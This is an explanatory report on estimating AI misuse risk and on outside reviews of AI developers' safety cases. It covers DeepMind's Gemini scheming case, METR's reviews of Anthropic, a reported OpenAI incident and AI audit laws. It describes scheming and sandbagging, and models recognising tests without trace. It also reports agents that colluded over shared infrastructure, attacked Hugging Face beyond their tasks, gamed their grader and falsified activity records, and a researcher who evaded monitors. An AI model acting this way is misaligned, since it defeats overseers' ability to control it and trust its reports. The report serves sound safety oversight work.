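A single estimate of the risk doesn't show what the forecaster assumed about each of these obstacles. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) made separate estimates for them, considering attacks by up to five people that start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. For each of three groups of people, the yearly risk is roughly the product of five numbers. The table shows his central values today and, after the arrow, with a future AI that enables another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and helps plan an attack.

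| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would avoid being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly risk (product) | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

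The products add up to about 0.16% today and 1.1% with the future AI. Righetti drew each number at random from a range many thousands of times and got 0.15% for today (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with the future AI (90% range 0.15% to 13%).

In the table, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the estimated risk today, but science graduates account for about 60% of it with the future AI. Nearly half of the increase in estimated risk depends on Righetti's guess that better odds of success would double the number of graduates and others who try. Without that doubling, the total would reach only about 0.7%. Laboratory trials can't test the guess because it concerns people's motives.

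Measurements can replace other guesses, such as Righetti's assumption about how much AI helps with laboratory work. The interval from Hong and colleagues' trial excludes a gain of 10 percentage points, and the trial's tasks were easier than making influenza virus from start to finish. The AI models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not reached the level Righetti assumed, at least for typical novices.

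The calculation can also include each safeguard at the step where it acts. Suppose, for illustration, that DNA screening halves the share of attackers in each group who avoid being stopped, and that safeguards on AI models remove 90% of the risk that AI adds.

| Safeguards | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| DNA screening only | 0.57% |
| AI safeguards only | 0.26% |
| Both | 0.13% |

With both safeguards in place, the risk is lower than it is today without the future AI, because screening also stops people who do not use AI. This kind of calculation estimates the effectiveness of each safeguard separately, which is not possible from the survey's two medians. Researchers can also use it to decide what to measure, such as the share of determined testers who get past a model's filters.

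Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's figures. They gave a low and a high value for each step, saw what those values implied, and then gave an overall estimate that could differ from the calculation. Their median overall estimates were 0.1% today and 0.6% with the future AI, close to his, although some reviewers' ranges for the same step did not overlap. The reviewers had read his draft before answering, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute had recommended the superforecasters from among those who took its own survey, and Righetti co-authored the laboratory trial, so these studies share people and probably some assumptions.

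Splitting the risk into steps has the same weaknesses as the event trees for reactors and the Kansas laboratory. Here the total leaves out governments, larger groups and accidents, and the steps may depend on one another. If the few people skilled enough to get past an AI model's filters are also good at deceiving DNA suppliers, the two safeguards will fail together more often than assumed in the last table. A single overall estimate can allow for all of this, but nobody except the forecaster can tell whether it does. Righetti's procedure of asking for both kinds of estimate seems best, because a large gap between them prompts the expert to look for a missing step or a careless guess.

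*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that this reliance on experts should decrease as test results and trials supply more of the values. Cybercrime may be an easier place to start because cyberattacks happen every day, so later records can show whether some of the estimates were right. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides cyberattacks into steps, uses records of past attacks and expert review to set values for a world with little or no AI, and then estimates how much AI changes each value. Nine security specialists took part in the elicitation. AI models also supplied some of the estimates, and only one expert checked these for implausible values, which gives little protection against errors that the models share.

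## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

The forecasters in the bioweapon surveys had to imagine the safeguards they were judging, whereas a reviewer of a safety case can examine a named AI model, a chain of reasoning and a set of test results. One group has reviewed such a case for Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, working almost entirely from published documents. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed several for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and saw confidential material.

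Most of these reviews deal with misalignment and scheming. An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and scheming if it also hides this from the people overseeing it. A field test of the defences would need a scheming model, which might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

### DeepMind's two branches

In its 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad. The company did not try to show that the model's aims were good, which is much harder.

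In the first branch of the argument, DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, meaning it can avoid its overseers' notice as well as the most skilled humans could. The other is at least basic situational awareness, meaning it knows what it is and where it is working, and can use that knowledge. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

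In the second branch, DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. As evidence, it cited five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, on which the model mostly did poorly.

If a schemer needs both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe. Suppose that after seeing the tests, an assessor still sees a 10% chance that the model has each ability. The assessor's remaining doubt about the model's safety depends on how those two chances combine.

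| Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|
| Either inability is enough, and the doubts are independent | 1% |
| Either inability is enough, but half of each doubt has a shared cause | 5% |
| The model is safe only if it lacks both abilities, and the doubts are independent | 19% |

The shared cause might be sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. This would spoil both sets of results, just as a flooded basement would disable both of the storm barrier's generators. The argument also depends on its first branch, the claim that a schemer needs both abilities. If there is a 20% chance that this claim is false, the argument has at least a 20% chance of failing, however good the tests are.

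### Six reviewers and four person-months

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published their assessment in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the 1998 and 2011 studies that drew on Sizewell B, also helped develop the review method, Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team had little contact with the company.

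The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view. Many of the main problems were already visible at this stage.

The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming to be safe. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also diagrammed a working AI system with eleven parts, including its memory, its tools, its monitors and the people who approve its actions. DeepMind had tested only one of these parts,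 the central language model.

### The comparison with employees

One premise in the first branch was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees, so they looked for counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put UK losses alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, people with permission to change an important system made a harmful change that got past the usual checks without exceptional stealth.

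Both examples were accidents, while DeepMind's case concerned sabotage, but they still count against the premise because a check that misses an honest mistake may also miss the same change made on purpose. The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, since its losses were less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The reviewers mention a third case, the bank Société Générale, only in passing. It is closer to sabotage because a trader there knowingly made huge unauthorised deals, but he also worked hard to hide them, which partly supports DeepMind.

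The CrowdStrike incident is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. DeepMind could instead claim that ordinary oversight makes such harm rare, but then the number of incidents would depend on how much work AI does. Suppose that oversight lets through one severe incident in every 10 million years of work. Google's 185,000 employees would cause one about every 54 years. AI agents doing as much work as 5 million people, under equally good oversight, would cause one every two years. DeepMind had noted that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than humans and may face weaker oversight.

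DeepMind cited expert consensus for its premise that a schemer needs situational awareness, but one of the two works it cited also describes dangerous failures that do not require it. The reviewers argued that a model's surroundings can partly make up for an ability it lacks. For example, a user may tell the model where it is working, or the model may cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. They therefore advised DeepMind to argue that the model lacks both abilities, as the last row of the table assumes.

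### How far the tests support the claims

To grade the evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The answer depends on the claim. Suppose models that lack a skill fail a test of it 90% of the time, and models that have the skill fail 30% of the time. If an assessor initially thinks a model is 50% likely to lack the skill, a failure raises that probability to 75%. Now suppose the concern is a broader ability, and models that have it fail the same test 70% of the time, while models that lack it still fail 90% of the time. From the same 50% starting point, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks the broader ability to only 56%.

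Barrett and colleagues did not calculate such figures for Gemini, because the inputs would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. They instead used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak confirmation |
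| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak confirmation |

The weak grades reflect flaws in the tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice and change a setting that blocked it, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it was bad at using tools. Nearly every test took place in a single session, so these tests could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

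Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's safety argument. One of the other three measured persuasion more than stealth, and AI models in that test swayed people's decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of cases. The two reviewers who did the grading found that it made them think harder about the evidence, but they did not find the grades directly useful.

### Arguing the opposite

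Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

The first criticism was that the tests observed behaviour, while DeepMind's claim was about hidden abilities. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might sandbag but had not ruled this out. The second was that DeepMind had described human oversight only in outline. AI agents can produce more work than people can check, and reviewers get tired, become too trusting or ignore repeated alarms. Third, the team argued that tests of a finished product are never enough in aviation or nuclear power, where the developer must also show that it has a sound process and a well-run organisation. Evidence of good production was half of the safety case at Sizewell B, but DeepMind's paper contained almost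 none.

The reviewers set one standard too high. They wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no one can demonstrate by testing from the outside. That is the figure for aviation, but British inspectors accepted 1 in 1,000 for Sizewell B's computers because the reactor had a good backup. An AI developer could likewise combine modest confidence in its tests with strong monitoring, but it would have to describe the monitoring.

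### Merits of the case, and DeepMind's response

The reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear claim, setting out its argument openly and publishing its tests for others to use. They listed 20 defeaters (reasons to doubt a step in the argument), 10 of which were already in DeepMind's paper. They criticized DeepMind for neither estimating the risk from these doubts nor explaining why it was acceptable.

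It is also unclear whether anyone relied on the case to make a decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's official description cites it, but DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, it is unfair to criticise the case for lacking a hazard log or numerical risk targets. The problems with the employee comparison and the narrow tests remain either way.

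The review does not record any reply from DeepMind to these criticisms. The closest thing to a defence is a clarification DeepMind gave beforehand, from which the reviewers understood that it had made its main claim broad on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This makes the case depend even more on oversight, for which the paper offered the least evidence. The review also came too late to affect the use of the model. DeepMind had expected the case to cover immediate successors for about four months, and the review appeared almost a year after the case.

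### METR's first review of Anthropic

Anthropic gave its reviewers much more. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day, after more than two months of work on drafts.

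METR saw the unredacted text, an internal review by another Anthropic team, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. It could also ask staff questions. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

This checklist led to the most useful discovery. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on reading it to detect bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Someone with only the public version would have had little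 chance of finding this mistake.

METR still had to take a lot on trust. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power was used for training. It planned to check the company's official answers for inconsistencies by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it interviewed only one, whose account broadly matched.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning was overconfident. Anthropic had argued that its model, Claude Opus 4, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might never need to write down simple thoughts, such as recognising a test, so it could behave well in tests without leaving any sign that it knew it was being tested. METR did not think this created much danger, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

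### Later reviews

The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

How much a clean assessment proves depends on how likely it was to detect dangerous goals. Suppose there was a 2% chance beforehand that a model had such goals. Finding none would reduce that chance to 0.2% if the assessment would detect them 90% of the time, but only to 1.4% if it would detect them 30% of the time. METR had reason to suspect a lower detection rate in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, because outsiders had seen the model misbehave in ways the assessment had not caught. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6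 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The Kansas laboratory's reviewers had no such evidence from real use. However, a few weeks of use can rule out only frequent failures, and it is weak evidence about whether a model is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

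The third review examined the risk that AI could automate research so well that progress became dangerously fast. Anthropic had based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, two people said it already could and three said it probably would. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

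METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. In March, METR had written that all five changed their answers, and it discovered the error only after Anthropic shared more about the survey.

The survey had worse flaws than the miscount. In its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR pointed out that the lowest option was a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40%, and Anthropic would still have reported that none believed it. Anthropic also followed up only on the alarming answers, so it could correct answers that were mistakenly alarming but not those that were mistakenly reassuring. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

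METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to show this. METR based its conclusion instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a whole field of research.

| METR review | Verdict on the risk | Main objection | Effect of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Agreed | The model might hide simple reasoning and recognise tests | 23 issues in an earlier draft fell to 12 |
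| March 2026 | Agreed | Tests might miss misaligned goals, and little evidence limited the model's abilities | METR dropped 8 issues, 2 of them significant |
| May 2026 | Agreed, on outside evidence | The survey could not support the conclusion | METR dropped 2 issues, expecting Anthropic to correct the report |

For both 2026 reports, METR published one review of the original text and another of the revised version. METR (2026) advised readers to use the first review, which shows what Anthropic got wrong before anyone outside the company checked the text.

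A progress report by METR (2026) describes a later exercise with more internal access, in which one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, although monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately.

In its later risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some outside reviewers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August 2026 the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety filter for chemical and biological risks, a subject METR's reviews had not covered. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists heavy grading pressure on the models'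 written reasoning among the report's other topics. METR had uncovered that problem with its checklist a year before.

### What access buys, and what it costs

The two kinds of review found different faults. Using only public documents, Barrett and colleagues found gaps in the logic, undefined terms and a premise that did not match history. METR found factual errors, such as the training pressure and the missing survey answer. It also learned privately that one of Anthropic's sabotage tests had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

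Access also made it easier to settle disagreements. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and withdrew or downgraded several criticisms after hearing the answers. Barrett and colleagues had to guess at information that DeepMind could have supplied quickly. But readers cannot check whether a private answer resolved an objection, so they have to trust METR's judgement that it did.

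Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would not much improve the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. Readers who cannot see the passages learn a good deal from this assessment. In 2025, METR had also persuaded Anthropic to say more about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models.

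Anthropic's control over publication is more troubling. For the 2026 reviews, it could remove sensitive details or veto the whole document. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction changed the wording of one minor point. It had also allowed METR to announce that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants to limit developers to redactions in future, which would be better. Barrett and colleagues had more freedom because DeepMind could only comment.

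None of these reviews gives a numerical estimate of the risk. "Very low but not negligible" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so METR and Anthropic might agree on the wording but hold quite different beliefs about the risk. Later events cannot show whether either was well calibrated.

### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI models' hacking skills. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, and gave each one a practice target. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

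In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report an investigation they carried out from inside OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They wrote that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents fully from one another. The result fell far short of that intention. Their description of the design can't be scored like a forecast, because it was written after the event and gives no failure rate.

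About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

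OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that marked their work, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some also falsified small parts of their own activity records, which Wijk and colleagues found in about 7% of the records they evaluated. A safety case that relies on reading such records would have to allow for this falsification.

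The number of agents made isolation much harder to guarantee. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way to reach the others, and OpenAI runs 20,000. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86.

Once one agent has opened a channel, the others only have to find it. A trial with a few hundred agents would probably have shown no problem, and an assessor who multiplied the agents' low individual failure rates would have badly underestimated the chance of a joint failure.

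Barrett and colleagues had come close to describing this event three months earlier. In one of their scenarios for DeepMind, which they rated moderately plausible, an agent reached outside systems from a badly isolated test. They added that many copies of a model might coordinate in ways that oversight designed for a single dishonest employee would not catch. The event supports their complaint that DeepMind had tested a model on its own and ignored the system around it, although one scenario coming true at another company does not validate the whole review.

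The incident also casts doubt on an argument that METR had accepted. In the February 2026 version of its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that if harmful information spread to hundreds of copies of a model over a few days, some human would probably come across it. METR agreed with this for models used inside the company. At OpenAI, agents set up their message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July, so someone who noticed after a few days might have been too late. Anthropic's monitoring may be better than OpenAI's was during these tests, but the argument should include an estimate of how quickly people would notice.

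### Investigating with the developer's permission

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day Wijk and colleagues published theirs. OpenAI's report drew partly on their investigation, but Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication or try to confirm its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some information.

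The outside investigators had unusual access, but the scope of their investigation was narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data. OpenAI chose which dates they would study. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

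METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its experiments. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text.

They also said they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, they said, but they stood by their conclusions.

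METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk that agents inside AI companies would escape human control. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its assessment period ended less than four months before the attack. A periodic review can become outdated as soon as a company starts a larger test or uses a more persistent model. After the incident, Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments.

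METR now wants companies to track such events systematically and have independent researchers lead or check the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of agents from large AI companies acting against their users' wishes, escaping from tests or falsifying results. METR is also asking to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access would go well beyond reading records, which show what the agents did in July but not what in their training led so many of them to join in.

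## Laws and proposals for independent assessment of AI developers

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports because Anthropic allowed it to, and OpenAI chose which dates the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study. Lawmakers in Illinois, California and the European Union have begun to establish such reviews in law, and some developers have voluntarily promised more access. These schemes differ in who chooses and pays the assessor, what the assessor may see, how much the public learns, and whether the assessor judges how well safeguards work or only whether the developer has followed its own policy.

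### A yearly audit in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's House had passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Audits start in 2028 for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

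The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to publish and comply with a framework, which is a policy on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee must not depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient.

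The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act gives the auditor a legal right to documents that METR could obtain only by agreement, but it does not mention any right to run experiments on the models.

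The auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. The developer's framework has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outsiders to assess whether those safeguards work. The Act sets no minimum for how well the safeguards must work. If a framework promises a filter on questions about dangerous viruses, the auditor can confirm that the filter is running. The company could pass even if half of all determined attackers got through.

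One clause might allow a tougher audit. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it is in the part of the Act that the auditor must check. A developer that publishes a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might therefore have to justify that figure. However, the clause exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer can avoid having to justify a figure by not publishing one.

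The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

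### California's rules for assessors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate assessors but do not require developers to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own tests, measures and methods. A company may pay the organization assessing it at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.

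*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible. Developers have one incentive to take part, which is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

SB 813 comes closer than the Illinois law to addressing whether safeguards work, because assessors are selected for their ability to judge risk. An earlier version went further. It would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for substantially safer systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission. It requires the assessing organisations to report every year on their methods and funding, but does not require anyone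 to publish an assessment of a particular system.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state law. The version published by CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026) forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to seek a job with the company during the audit. A former employee of the company who had an important part in the audited work must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them join as soon as it ends.

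AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. Outsiders could use this list to judge how far to trust a favourable result, but the auditor is only required to give the report to the company.

### The European Commission's own evaluations

Under the European Union's AI Act, the regulator can choose the assessor. Article 92, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's answers do not establish whether it has complied with the law, or when the office wants to investigate Union-wide risks. An evaluation of those risks could directly test whether a safeguard works, regardless of what the developer has promised in its policy.

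The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf, and would presumably pay them. CMS, a law firm, reported that the draft rules would let the Commission demand source code, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access.

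Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, some of them about developers' use of independent evaluators. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

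If she is right, asking a company more questions will not be enough, because it cannot report what it has not noticed. An evaluation with direct access might find it. The law also provides for a scientific panel whose alerts can prompt an evaluation. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU Article 92 |
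|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for developers? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Yes, if the AI Office decides to evaluate |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | Whoever wants the assessment; the assessed company may pay | Not fixed; the audited company may pay | The Commission chooses and presumably pays |
| What may the assessor see? | All materials reasonably necessary | What the parties agree | What the parties agree, with gaps listed | What the Commission specifies |
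| What does the assessor judge? | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | Risk, by approved assessors' own methods | Compliance with state law | Compliance or large-scale risk |
| What must become public? | A summary and a redacted report | The criteria for assessors, not the assessments | Auditors' details, not their findings | The rules protect confidential information |

### Promises without legal force

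On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can watch tests as they happen, whereas auditors usually arrive after the documents are finished. An embedded evaluator with access to the network traffic during OpenAI's July tests might have noticed that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages.

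Evaluators who spend months working inside a company may come to share its staff's assumptions, and the company can stop inviting them. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, its AI Office is asking experts how such embedded evaluations should work. The office may be able to solve the second problem by making these evaluations part of its own, so that developers could not end them at will.

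On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it is a weaker guarantee than the Illinois law even where their provisions are similar.

OpenAI also proposed in September that developers make safety cases before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases normally support a decision to deploy a system. A case for further training is harder to write because the model does not exist yet. Reviewers could still examine how well the company isolates its agents, who monitors them and how fast staff can stop a run. It makes sense to examine these before training, since OpenAI's agents attacked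 Hugging Face during a test, not after a product launch.

Such a case would address whether the safeguards work, a question a compliance audit can leave out. It would restrain a developer only if someone outside the company had the power to reject it, which the Kansas laboratory's reviewers lacked.

### Scoring what the policies promise

An audit against a developer's own framework can be only as demanding as that framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

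| Area | What a good framework contains | Median score | Best of the 12 on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Ways to find new dangers and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | A limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards specified in advance, and checks that they still work | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Named decision-makers, internal audit and outside scrutiny | 20% | 75% |

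The four figures in the last column average 54%, the same as the overall figure, so Stelling and colleagues probably gave the four areas equal weight. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as whether to pause development.

Wording like this makes a policy hard to break. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its risk assessment to models used inside the company "in some cases". An auditor could hardly find that OpenAI had violated that promise without knowing which cases it meant.

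Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not its quality, and that written commitments may not match practice. A company can therefore score higher than another and have a worse safeguard. For example, a company whose policy names a responsible executive and a test for its filter might score 60% even though the filter lets 30% of determined attackers through, while a company whose policy is two vague pages might score 10% even though its filter lets only 1% through. Outsiders can still check the first company's policy by asking whether the executive exists and whether the filter passed the test.

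Illinois can penalise a company for not following its own safety framework, and California already has fines of up to $1 million for similar violations. A precise promise therefore creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids, which may discourage companies from making precise promises. Public scoring encourages them to be precise, though probably less strongly.

### A public record for one safeguard

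A short public record could set a developer's claim beside an outside assessment. Everything in the following example is invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | A filter that blocks help with making dangerous viruses |
| Claimed failure rate | At most 1 in 100 determined attackers obtains useful instructions |
| Conditions | One person working for 20 hours through the public service |
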